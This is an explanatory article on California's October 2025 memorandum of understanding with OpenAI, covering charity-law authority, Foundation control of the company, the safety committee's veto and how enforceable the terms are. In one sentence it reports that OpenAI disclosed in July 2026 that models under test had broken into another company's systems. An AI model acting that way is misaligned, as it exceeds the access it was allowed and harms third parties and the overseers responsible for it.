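# California's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on its 2025 restructuring

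## Why did OpenAI have to negotiate with California's Attorney General?

On 27 October 2025, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, entered into a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit business into a corporation with ordinary shares, which both sides called the recapitalization. The nonprofit made commitments about control of the business, safety and OpenAI's California headquarters, and Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization. The California Attorney General's Office (2025) published the text, which has 28 numbered paragraphs. The nonprofit, then named OpenAI, Inc., is now the OpenAI Foundation ("the Foundation"), and the business is OpenAI Group PBC ("the company").

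Most companies can reorganise without negotiating with a state attorney general, but a charity controlled OpenAI, and California's Attorney General supervises charities and can take them to court.

### A charity with a business underneath

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others set up OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation under Delaware law. A nonprofit has no shareholders and must use its assets for its stated purpose. OpenAI's founding certificate described its property as "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes and barred any private person from benefiting from that property. Since 2020 the purpose has been to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI calls this its mission, and defines AGI as AI that runs largely on its own and outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

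OpenAI needed more money than it had raised in donations. OpenAI (2024) reported receiving $137 million in cash donations, plus computing credits, and said that in 2019 it expected to need on the order of $10 billion. That year the board created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and kept control of it. Investors agreed in writing that the mission came before their returns, which were capped. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit.

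By the end of 2024, OpenAI was saying that investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" to invest at the scale it now needed. It proposed a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation whose charter names a public benefit. Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance that benefit against the interests of shareholders and of other people the business materially affects. They may therefore weigh the public benefit against profit, whereas a charity's directors must put its purpose first.

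| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board | The PBC's board | The Foundation, which appoints and removes the company's directors |
| Investors' returns | Capped, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Ordinary shares | Ordinary shares, no cap |
| Duty of those in charge | Mission ahead of profit | Balance the mission with other interests | The same balance, except that only the mission counts on safety and security |

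### Why California had a say, and Delaware too

A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors for mismanagement, and its beneficiaries may be the public at large, so the job of holding it to its purpose falls mainly to the state. California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act (Government Code § 12580 onwards) gives the Attorney General primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, making charities comply with their articles of incorporation, and protecting their assets. Under § 12588, he can investigate a charity's transactions, order people to answer questions under oath, and demand records. Section 12591 preserves his older common-law powers.

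California courts treat a charitable corporation's property as held in a "charitable trust", as if a donor had given it for the purposes in the corporation's articles, even if nobody signed a trust deed. In *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (1953), the state's Supreme Court held that such a corporation could not legally divert its assets to non-charitable purposes. A charity can still exchange one asset for another of fair value, so much of the argument over OpenAI concerned what the nonprofit gave up and what it received.

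OpenAI's incorporation in Delaware complicated California's claim to authority over it. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts generally apply the law of the state that chartered a corporation to its internal governance, such as its bylaws and board meetings. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent to Bonta, made the fullest public case for California's authority. The petitioners argued that the doctrine yields when another state has a more significant relationship to the matter, and that OpenAI had always had its headquarters, operations and charitable assets in California. The Act also suggests that California has authority, because its definition of a charitable corporation, in § 12582.1, includes "foreign" corporations, meaning those from other states, that do business or hold property in California for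 charitable purposes.

In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the scope of his authority was not worth debating while the two sides were cooperating. By October, OpenAI had gone further and signed a memorandum whose recitals list the nonprofit among the bodies the Act covers. Paragraph 6 adds that the nonprofit "operates and holds charitable assets in California".

Delaware's interest was simpler, since it had chartered the nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under Delaware law the Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". OpenAI therefore needed both Delaware and California not to object. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, hired the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser and coordinated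 with Bonta.

### The first plan and its opponents

The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) made California's questions public. On 6 December 2024 Christopher Lamerdin, one of Bonta's deputies, wrote to OpenAI to ask how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit and what those assets were worth. Three weeks later OpenAI published its plan. The new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

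In a petition dated 9 April 2025, the coalition accused OpenAI of letting charitable assets pass into private hands. The petitioners argued that by 2019 the charity had not only cash but also research, software and a team of scientists, all built up with tax-exempt donations. Moving these into a for-profit that year was tolerable, they said, only because the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. In November 2023, the board tried to use its power by firing Altman as chief executive. Microsoft, the main corporate investor, and OpenAI's staff, many of whom had money at stake, opposed the firing. Altman returned, and the directors who had opposed him left. The petitioners saw this as proof that the board's control had already failed in practice, and said OpenAI was now proposing to abolish it formally. They asked Bonta to sue, to establish the full value of the charity's assets and to have them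 transferred to an independent nonprofit.

California had handled a similar case in the 1990s, when Blue Cross of California moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary and two foundations ended up with more than $3 billion in stock, according to The Markup.

A second group wanted the nonprofit to keep the business rather than be paid for it. In an open letter to both Attorneys General, Not for Private Gain (2025), a group of legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, argued that no sum of money would serve the mission as well as control over a leading AI developer. Fortune reported that its backers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The group also argued that Bonta and Jennings could enforce the directors' duty to the public as long as the nonprofit ran the business. Once a PBC ran it, only shareholders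 could sue over the balance between mission and profit, and they would have every reason to favour profit. The first plan would thus have ended the two officials' authority over the business, which probably did as much as any question of valuation to make the plan hard for them to accept.

### OpenAI changes course and answers its critics

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control. OpenAI (2025) said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both Attorneys General. The for-profit would still become a PBC and lose its profit caps, but the nonprofit would control it. Jennings, quoted in Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), said she would check the new plan against OpenAI's charitable purpose and make sure the nonprofit "retains appropriate control".

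Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta a 13-page answer to the coalition, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They denied that anyone had diverted assets. They wrote that in 2019 the nonprofit had exchanged certain assets for a stake in the for-profit, at a fair value supported by an independent appraisal, and that this stake was now its main charitable asset and still served charitable purposes. They also argued that the old health-care cases didn't apply, because those cases rested on a statute about health facilities and because OpenAI's nonprofit was not converting.

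The lawyers argued that OpenAI needed to change its structure to raise enough money. Training GPT-3, released in 2020, had taken more than 17,000 times the computing power used for GPT-1 two years earlier, and rivals without a charitable mission were spending tens of billions of dollars a year. The lawyers said many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its structure, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. They warned that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no duty to humanity would build AGI instead.

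This is a serious argument, but it shows only why investors wanted ordinary shares, not why the charity should give up its claim on profits above the cap. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, has argued that a ceiling of 100 times the investment hardly limits fundraising. OpenAI's argument also conflicts with a Bloomberg report that the company had more demand from investors than it could accept in its October 2024 funding round. The newsletter Obsolete, which obtained the letter, pointed to that report in its analysis, *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

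The lawyers spent much of the letter on Musk, who had left OpenAI, started a competitor and sued to stop the restructuring. They wrote that the petitioners' legal positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". Meta, another competitor, had also urged Bonta to block the change. But Not for Private Gain told Obsolete that it had taken no money from competitors and that none of its signatories worked for one, and Orson Aguilar, a leader of the California coalition, objected to the insinuation. In April, Bonta's office had declined to join Musk's lawsuit, saying it did not see how the action served the public interest, according to Tong's Reuters report, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

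One complaint in the letter was unfair. In April, the coalition had written that OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control over its core work. That was OpenAI's published plan at the time, but the lawyers called the claim untrue.

### Altman, Bonta and the threat to leave

Talks continued through the summer and came to include safety. In September, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions, the two Attorneys General wrote to OpenAI's board. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that they called the deaths unacceptable and said OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely. They were treating product safety as a matter of charity law, which gave them a reason to negotiate over safety as well as money.

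OpenAI also had leverage. That same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the restructuring. A spokesperson said the company had no concrete plans to move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*.

Altman then spoke to Bonta directly about two weeks before the deal became public, which puts the call around the time OpenAI gave formal notice of the recapitalization, on 10 and 13 October. According to the Journal, as summarised by Asianet Newsable, Altman said that he wanted OpenAI to stay in California and that it would neither leave nor sue if Bonta blocked the restructuring. The Journal also reported that Bonta had a lawsuit ready to file and held back after OpenAI agreed to several terms. In his own post of 28 October, Altman wrote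 that he had told Bonta OpenAI would not "threaten to leave if sued", but did not mention suing the state. In both accounts, Altman gave up the threat to leave while Bonta could still sue.

Lawyers for both sides signed the memorandum on 27 October. The next day, Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection with largely similar terms, and OpenAI's board chair announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the recapitalization was complete. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta described a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations". He said the concessions would ensure that charitable assets were used for their intended purpose, that safety came first and that OpenAI stayed in California.

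### What "shall not object" means

In paragraph 22, Bonta agreed that, based on the information OpenAI had given him, he "shall not object to the Recapitalization". This promise applies only if OpenAI left out no fact material to his review, no material change in its business made that information out of date, and the nonprofit's board approved the deal. Bonta also relied on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit.

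Bonta's non-objection is not a licence or an endorsement. He did not rule that the recapitalization was lawful or certify its price, and he assumed its fairness. In paragraph 28 he says that he relies solely on what OpenAI told him and reserves all his rights. If that information turned out to be false or incomplete, he would have grounds to say that his promise not to object no longer held.

The promise is also narrow in subject. Under paragraph 23, the memorandum applies only to its parties and does not affect their rights in any other transaction or lawsuit. Musk could continue his legal fight against the restructuring, and his lawyer vowed the next day to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The memorandum also left Bonta free to sue over other conduct, as he did in November 2026 over how OpenAI develops and tests its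 models (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

Even so, OpenAI got what it most needed, which was to close the deal without the threat of a state lawsuit. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had made part of its investment conditional on the restructuring and now approved the remaining $22.5 billion. Bonta got written commitments, including continued nonprofit control and advance notice of major changes, without risking a loss in court. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission. The profit caps were not restored, and in their place the Foundation received shares worth about $130 billion, with a right to more if the company's value rises far enough.

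## What did OpenAI agree to?

OpenAI's commitments take up the first 21 paragraphs of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Some give the Foundation real power over the company, such as the power to stop a model release. Others repeat duties that OpenAI already had, or are worded so loosely that OpenAI could hardly break them.

### Control of the company

The Foundation controls the company through special shares called Class N stock. As long as it holds them, paragraph 2 gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. This control does not depend on how much of the company the Foundation owns. Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that, under the company's corporate charter, one Class N share is enough to carry a majority of the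 votes for directors.

Under paragraph 7, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

1. amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines;
2. change the article of its charter that states its mission, which paragraph 3 requires to be identical to the Foundation's;
3. sell material assets or go through a "Deemed Liquidation Event", which in venture-capital contracts usually means a merger or a sale of substantially the whole business;
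4. issue more Class N stock;
5. create or issue other shares that can vote on directors, with exceptions for one class, the Class B stock;
6. change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Foundation as holder of the Class N stock.

The list does not include hiring or firing the chief executive. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board could fire Altman directly because it managed the business. Now the company's board makes that decision, and if the Foundation disagreed, it would first have to replace the company's directors.

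The Foundation also shares its power to remove directors. The company's charter lets other shareholders remove up to one-third of the board in any 12-month period if holders of two-thirds of the votes not held by the Foundation agree. On a nine-member board, that would be up to three directors. When the recapitalization closed, Microsoft owned about 27 percent of the company, and employees and other investors owned 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. If votes are proportional to ownership, two-thirds of that combined 74 percent is just over 49 percent of the company, so employees and other investors could not have removed a director without Microsoft.

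Not for Private Gain warned that shareholders could use this power against directors who seemed too devoted to the mission. Fried and Reiter think it has "little bite", because the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seat with anyone it chooses. They are probably right that the Foundation would remain in control, but a director who wants to keep the seat may still take the threat seriously.

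A bigger weakness is the overlap between the two boards. At closing, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the Foundation's directors also largely defer to Altman. Paragraph 14 requires at least one more "current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board by 28 October 2026, a year after the recapitalization. Under paragraph 21, directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

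All of these rights also depend on the Foundation keeping its Class N stock, and paragraph 2 lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up that stock.

### Safety and security

Fried and Reiter point out that Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance public benefit against profit but doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Directors could give profit a third of the weight, or a fifth. They could also give the mission very little, so it matters a great deal which decisions the balancing rule doesn't cover.

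Paragraph 8 says the company's charter must require directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests or anything else. The charter also shields directors from liability for following this rule, so an investor could not win damages from a director who delayed a profitable model on safety grounds.

The Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over safety, and paragraph 9 keeps it within the Foundation. The Foundation and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with earlier practice. Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The first chair, Zico Kolter, can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and the company must give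 him the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive on safety. Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

Suppose the company has built a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and wants to launch it ahead of a competitor. Its staff test the model and conclude that it falls below the threshold at which OpenAI's rules would block a release, but the company still needs the committee's approval. If the committee thinks the tests were too short, it can ask for more testing, require the company to limit access to vetted customers, or halt the launch. The committee may not consider the lost revenue. If the dispute reaches the company's directors, they may not consider it either, so they would have no legitimate commercial reason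 to press for an early launch.

Commercial pressure could still influence the committee's decisions. A director can restate a commercial argument as an argument about the mission, as OpenAI's lawyers did when they warned Bonta about falling behind rivals. A committee member who believed such an argument could approve a risky launch and honestly claim to have considered only the mission. The memorandum requires only the committee's chair to stay off the company's board, and the other members all sat on that board at closing.

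The company might also argue that a decision has nothing to do with safety, since the parties did not define "safety and security". Paragraph 8 covers everything the committee's members do in that role but doesn't settle which decisions the company must bring to them. Fried and Reiter expect the committee's veto to reach widely, because so many AI projects raise safety issues. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, expected the opposite. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes the group's prediction that OpenAI would try to classify pricing, partnerships, launch dates and the allocation of computing power as ordinary business.

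OpenAI has not published two documents that could help settle this. The first is the contract that gives the committee its approval right, which OpenAI must send to the Attorney General. The second is a written resolution of 15 September 2024, in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking for the resolution and the relevant contract language in September 2026.

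It is also unclear what the committee can do before a release. Under paragraph 9 it oversees model development as well as deployment, but the strongest measure named in paragraph 11 is halting a release. The term "mitigation measures" might cover stopping a training run or a test, but the parties did not say whether it does. The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems.

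The other safety terms are weaker. In paragraph 12, OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others. The clause contains no specific measure, deadline or test, despite the September letter from the two Attorneys General about deaths linked to ChatGPT. Paragraph 4 requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its corporate charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Not for Private Gain welcomed paragraph 4 but noted that this promise would be legally binding only if it were in the corporate charter.

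### Headquarters, resources and reporting

Paragraph 1 keeps both headquarters in California, but makes this subject to the Foundation's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. A board that concluded in good faith that the mission required a move could therefore argue that the clause allowed it. The opening recitals also state that the company will hire more people in California and expand its offices there, but no numbered paragraph sets a target for either.

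Paragraph 13, on resources, is stronger. It obliges the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research, intellectual property, AI models and other support that it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent, and any sharing of research or intellectual property must preserve its value. The Foundation could use this clause to get engineers and computing power for its charitable work and also for its own safety checks, since the committee's members are part-time directors who could not examine a frontier model by themselves.

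Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's own board decides who qualifies. Not for Private Gain objected that OpenAI already counted some directors as independent despite their ties to it through other organisations. Paragraph 16 allows only independent directors on the committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance, so Altman cannot serve on them.

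The company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission (paragraph 17). This goes beyond Delaware law, which does not require PBCs to report publicly, but the parties did not specify what a report must contain. Under paragraph 18, members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the Attorney General's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must agree an agenda with the office beforehand and supply timely information about its operations.

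### Advance notice of major changes

Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give the Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the mission in the company's charter;
- a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces the rights of the Class N stock in another way;
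- a move of either headquarters out of California.

Suppose the Foundation wants to let the company move its headquarters to Texas and delivers a complete notice at 6 p.m. on Friday 4 December 2026. Under paragraph 20, a notice that arrives after 5 p.m. counts as filed on the next business day, which is Monday 7 December. On the natural reading, the 21 days end on 28 December, when the Foundation could consent. The parties did not extend the period for holidays, so the Attorney General's review would include Christmas.

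The notice must include all material facts, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. If the Attorney General's staff found a gap and the Foundation filled it on 16 December, the staff could argue that the period ran until 6 January 2027. The Attorney General can hire outside experts for the review and charge their reasonable costs to the Foundation. Paragraph 19 gives him time to examine a change but no power to veto it, so he would have to go to court to stop it.

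The four triggers cover less than the approval rights in paragraph 7:

| Proposed change | Foundation's approval (¶7) | 21 days' notice to the state (¶19) |
|---|---|---|
| Change the company's mission | Yes | Yes |
| Reduce Class N rights through the charter | Yes, if the harm is disproportionate | Yes, if the reduction is material |
| Reduce Class N rights through the bylaws | Yes, if the harm is disproportionate | No, unless control changes |
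| Sell material assets without a change of control | Yes | No |
| Amend the Corporate Governance Guidelines | Yes | No |
| Move a headquarters out of California | Not listed | Yes |

The most important gap concerns asset sales. The company could sell a major research division or a set of data centres while remaining under the Foundation's control. The Foundation would have to approve the sale, but nobody would have to give the Attorney General 21 days' notice. He might hear of it at a quarterly meeting, possibly after the sale.

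If the Foundation gave up its Class N stock, that would presumably count as a change of control, since its power over the company rests on that stock. However, the parties did not define "change of control."

The headquarters clause has the reverse problem. The Foundation must give notice before it consents to a move, but paragraph 7 does not require the company to get that consent. If no other agreement requires it, the company could move and argue that no notice was due.

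Changes to the Safety and Security Committee follow separate rules. Paragraph 11 requires advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority but sets no minimum period, so one day's notice might be enough. Paragraph 9 requires only that OpenAI promptly send the Attorney General any material amendment to the committee's contract with the company. An amendment that cut the committee's authority would presumably need advance notice as well.

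### What the Foundation received

The memorandum does not specify how much of the company the Foundation should own, and in paragraph 22 Bonta relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was fair. The Foundation received 26 percent, worth about $130 billion at the company's valuation of roughly $500 billion. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* notes that this was an estimate because the company's shares do not trade publicly. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain valued the stake at close to $200 billion.

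The Foundation's right to further shares is a warrant. The Foundation will receive shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that level, the more shares it will receive. If OpenAI issued no new shares, a tenfold rise would value the company at about $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant could yield. Not for Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would encourage the Foundation to favour speed when the public needed caution.

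Critics argue that the nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the caps for far less than the claim was worth. Mowshowitz put the loss at more than $250 billion and saw a plausible case for over $500 billion. He also cited Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps added up to about $272 billion.

A simplified calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose investors could receive at most $272 billion and the nonprofit would get everything beyond that.

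| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $78 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |

On these assumptions, the Foundation is better off under the new deal if OpenAI does moderately well, and much worse off if it does extremely well, which is the outcome the caps were designed for. The true break-even point is probably higher, since Levine made his estimate before later funding rounds and Mowshowitz thinks it was too low even then. The calculation also leaves out the warrant and any profit the nonprofit would have received below the caps. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps, so outsiders cannot do the calculation accurately.

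OpenAI argued in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors. It described the change as a simplification and "not a sale". The nonprofit's board consulted independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously.

Earlier offers can be roughly compared with the stake the Foundation received. In January 2025, the nonprofit's proposed stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion. The following month, a group led by Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board refused, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI was then reportedly raising money at a valuation of $340 billion, so Musk's bid equaled about 29 percent of that. This is slightly more than the share the Foundation eventually got, but Musk was also bidding for control, which the Foundation has kept.

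The memorandum does not protect the Foundation's 26 percent stake from shrinking either. Under paragraph 7, the company can issue shares without the Foundation's approval if they carry no vote on directors, and each new share reduces the Foundation's percentage.

### Where California went further than Delaware

Most of these terms also appear in the Delaware statement. Not for Private Gain pairs the matching paragraphs of the two documents, which cover the rules on safety, independent directors, public reports, meetings, notice and paid experts. California's main addition is the headquarters commitment in paragraph 1. Paragraph 6, on charitable assets in California, also appears to have no Delaware equivalent.

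California's terms may also differ from Delaware's in requiring notice of a move out of the state. The Delaware Department of Justice described its right as advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which would not obviously include a change of address. Jennings issued Delaware's terms in her own statement, while a lawyer for OpenAI signed California's.

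## How binding are the terms, and who can enforce them?

A memorandum of understanding can be anything from a loose statement of intent to a contract, and courts decide which by reading its wording. OpenAI's memorandum mostly reads like a contract. In the California Attorney General's Office text, the commitments follow the words "It is therefore agreed", and each side gave something up in exchange. Under paragraph 26, the two signatories, a senior assistant attorney general and an OpenAI deputy general counsel, confirm that they have authority to bind their side. Paragraph 24 sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, and paragraph 27 prevents either side from ending the agreement without the other's written consent.

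OpenAI could still argue that some terms are not promises. The commitments appear under the heading "Representations", and a representation is usually a statement that the other side relies on, such as a seller's statement that a house has no damp. OpenAI could say that it was only describing the structure it was about to create, and then did create. That argument might work for the statement that Zico Kolter would chair the Safety and Security Committee when the deal closed, but it works badly for annual reports and 21-day notices, which OpenAI could only deliver later. A court would probably treat most of the terms as promises.

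The bigger weakness is that the parties set no penalty for a breach, appointed no outside monitor and gave members of the public no express right to enforce the terms.

A consent judgment would have been stronger. To get one, an attorney general files a lawsuit and both sides ask a judge to turn their settlement into a court order. The judge can hold a company in contempt and fine it for breaking the order. Bonta never sued over the restructuring, so no judge approved the memorandum. If OpenAI broke a term, he would have to sue, prove the breach and persuade a judge to order compliance. OpenAI would be in contempt only if it then disobeyed that order. A judge would also normally have to approve changes to a consent judgment, whereas a future Attorney General could release OpenAI from the memorandum just by agreeing in writing to do so.

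The state has to rely on other laws for penalties. Its November 2026 lawsuit seeks $2,500 for each violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

### If OpenAI withheld information

Bonta may have more leverage through the conditions on his promise not to object. The promise holds only if OpenAI left out no material fact, and in May 2026 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked him to revisit the deal on that ground. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) says that evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman suggested OpenAI had withheld important facts. The coalition pointed to text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives about the choice of directors. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that the coalition also wanted Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with Cerebras,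 a chip maker.

Evidence of a conflict of interest doesn't prove that OpenAI hid the conflict from Bonta, whose office had been asking questions for well over a year. To find out whether it did, he would have to compare the trial evidence with what OpenAI gave him, which the public cannot do.

If California's attorney general found a serious omission and sued under charity law, a judge would probably hesitate to undo the recapitalization, because OpenAI has raised another $122 billion since then, according to Not For Private Gain. An order to give the Foundation more shares seems more likely. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), two coalition members, warn investors about such an order in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, and say that no independent appraiser confirmed the Foundation got fair value. That claim is hard to reconcile with Delaware's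 review, for which the state's Department of Justice hired Moelis "to fully analyze the proposed transaction".

Paragraph 22 also makes the non-objection conditional on no "material change" in OpenAI's business that would require OpenAI to update its information. The parties didn't say when this condition ends. The most sensible reading is that it applied until the deal closed, because OpenAI's business changes materially every few months and the promise would otherwise have been worth very little.

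### Does the memorandum bind the company?

Only the Attorney General and the Foundation are parties to the memorandum. OpenAI filed the company's charter on 28 October 2025, the day after the signing, so the company could not have signed in its present form. The lawyer who signed worked for an operating subsidiary but signed on behalf of the nonprofit. A parent's contract does not normally bind its subsidiaries, and paragraph 23 limits the terms to the parties.

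The safer reading of the memorandum is that the Foundation promised to make the company do what the terms require. If the company failed to publish its annual report, the Attorney General would sue the Foundation and ask the court to make the Foundation use its power over the company's board. The company itself is arguably bound too, because the parties defined "OpenAI" as the nonprofit together with its subsidiaries, and several paragraphs set out what the company "will" do.

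The company's charter, its contracts with the Foundation and ordinary law all bind it directly. Bonta could therefore name both the company and the Foundation in his November lawsuit without settling whom the memorandum binds.

### Which terms are strongest?

| Where the term gets its force | Examples | Who could enforce it most directly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's charter | Control of the board (¶2), shared mission (¶3), approval rights (¶7), mission-only rule on safety (¶8) | The Foundation and, within limits, other shareholders | "Safety and security" has no definition |
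| Contracts between the Foundation and the company | The committee's approval right (¶9), free staff and resources (¶13) | The Foundation | The contracts are secret, and mostly the same directors sit on both sides |
| A date or number in the memorandum | A second separate director (¶14), annual report (¶17), 21 days' notice (¶19) | The Attorney General | OpenAI can comply in form only |
| General wording in the memorandum | Headquarters (¶1), protecting teenagers (¶12) | The Attorney General, with difficulty | A judge would have little to order |

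The charter terms are the strongest because they don't depend on the memorandum. A corporate act that breaks the charter can be invalid under Delaware law, and the company needs the Foundation's approval to change the charter's most important provisions. Law professor Michael Dorff argued before the deal, in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, that putting commitments in a publicly filed charter would make them "public and durable". *Not For Private Gain* warned in May 2025 that the company's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the charter gave them one. The Attorneys General obtained that duty only for safety and security decisions.

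Shareholders may also be able to enforce part of the charter. Under Delaware law, holders of at least 2 percent of a PBC's shares can sue over its directors' duty to balance profit with the public benefit. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator and co-author of Not for Private Gain's statements, argues in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast interview, that having the safety mission in the charter makes such a suit more likely to succeed if the company sacrifices safety for profit. But few investors with a stake that large would want to sue OpenAI for putting profit first.

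The committee's approval right could be as powerful as anything in the charter, but it comes from a contract. If the company ignored the contract, the Foundation would have to decide whether to sue a company that most of the Foundation's own directors run. The Attorney General could step in by arguing that the Foundation had failed to protect its rights, but that would be slower.

The Attorney General can most easily enforce promises that include a date or a number, because it is clear whether they were kept. One example is the requirement that the Foundation have a second separate director by 28 October 2026. A judge could order the Foundation to appoint that director but could not ensure that the person would think independently.

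The promise to "continue to undertake measures" to protect teenagers is nearly unenforceable as a contract term. California courts will not order a party to perform an agreement whose terms are too vague to show what it must do (Civil Code § 3390). OpenAI could cite almost any new parental control as such a measure. A state that wanted to require specific protections would do better to use consumer law or pass a new statute.

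Members of the public would find it hard to enforce any of these terms under either the memorandum or charity law. A private person can sue in the state's name only if California's Attorney General allows it. Musk sued as a former donor, and a jury rejected his case in May 2026 because he had waited too long, The Sacramento Bee reported.

### Could California stop OpenAI from leaving?

Suppose the Foundation's board decides in 2027 to move both headquarters to Texas, arguing that lighter regulation there would help it advance the mission.

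If the Foundation agreed to the move without giving notice, the Attorney General would have a good case, because the duty to give notice is precise. A judge could halt the move until the Foundation had filed a complete notice and 21 days had passed. That would give the state time and information, but OpenAI could still leave afterwards.

If the Foundation gave notice, the Attorney General would have to rely on paragraph 1, which is subject to the mission and to the directors' duties under Delaware law. Courts usually accept a business decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a personal stake. The Attorney General would therefore look for emails or minutes showing that the real aim was to save money or escape state oversight. The overlapping boards would help him, because directors who also owe duties to the company's shareholders are harder to present as disinterested.

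Even a win in court might not achieve much. A judge could declare a breach and block the move, but would be reluctant to spend years supervising where a company's executives work. The parties also didn't define "headquarters", so OpenAI could keep a head office in San Francisco and move most of its staff. Damages would be hard to calculate. The recitals put OpenAI's economic benefit to California at more than a billion dollars a year, but contain no promise that it will continue.

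The state also could not easily rely on Altman's assurance to Bonta, made before the deal, that OpenAI would not threaten to leave, because paragraph 25 excludes any understanding outside the written text, "oral or otherwise". The conversation might still be evidence if the state claimed that OpenAI had misled it about its plans.

The Foundation would still be bound by the memorandum if it left California, because it has accepted the San Francisco court's jurisdiction and cannot end the agreement alone. Those terms could become valuable to California, because the Attorney General's statutory authority over an out-of-state charity depends on its doing business or holding property in the state. The headquarters clause would probably delay a move and make it more embarrassing, but would not prevent a determined board from leaving.

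### Is the Foundation's control real?

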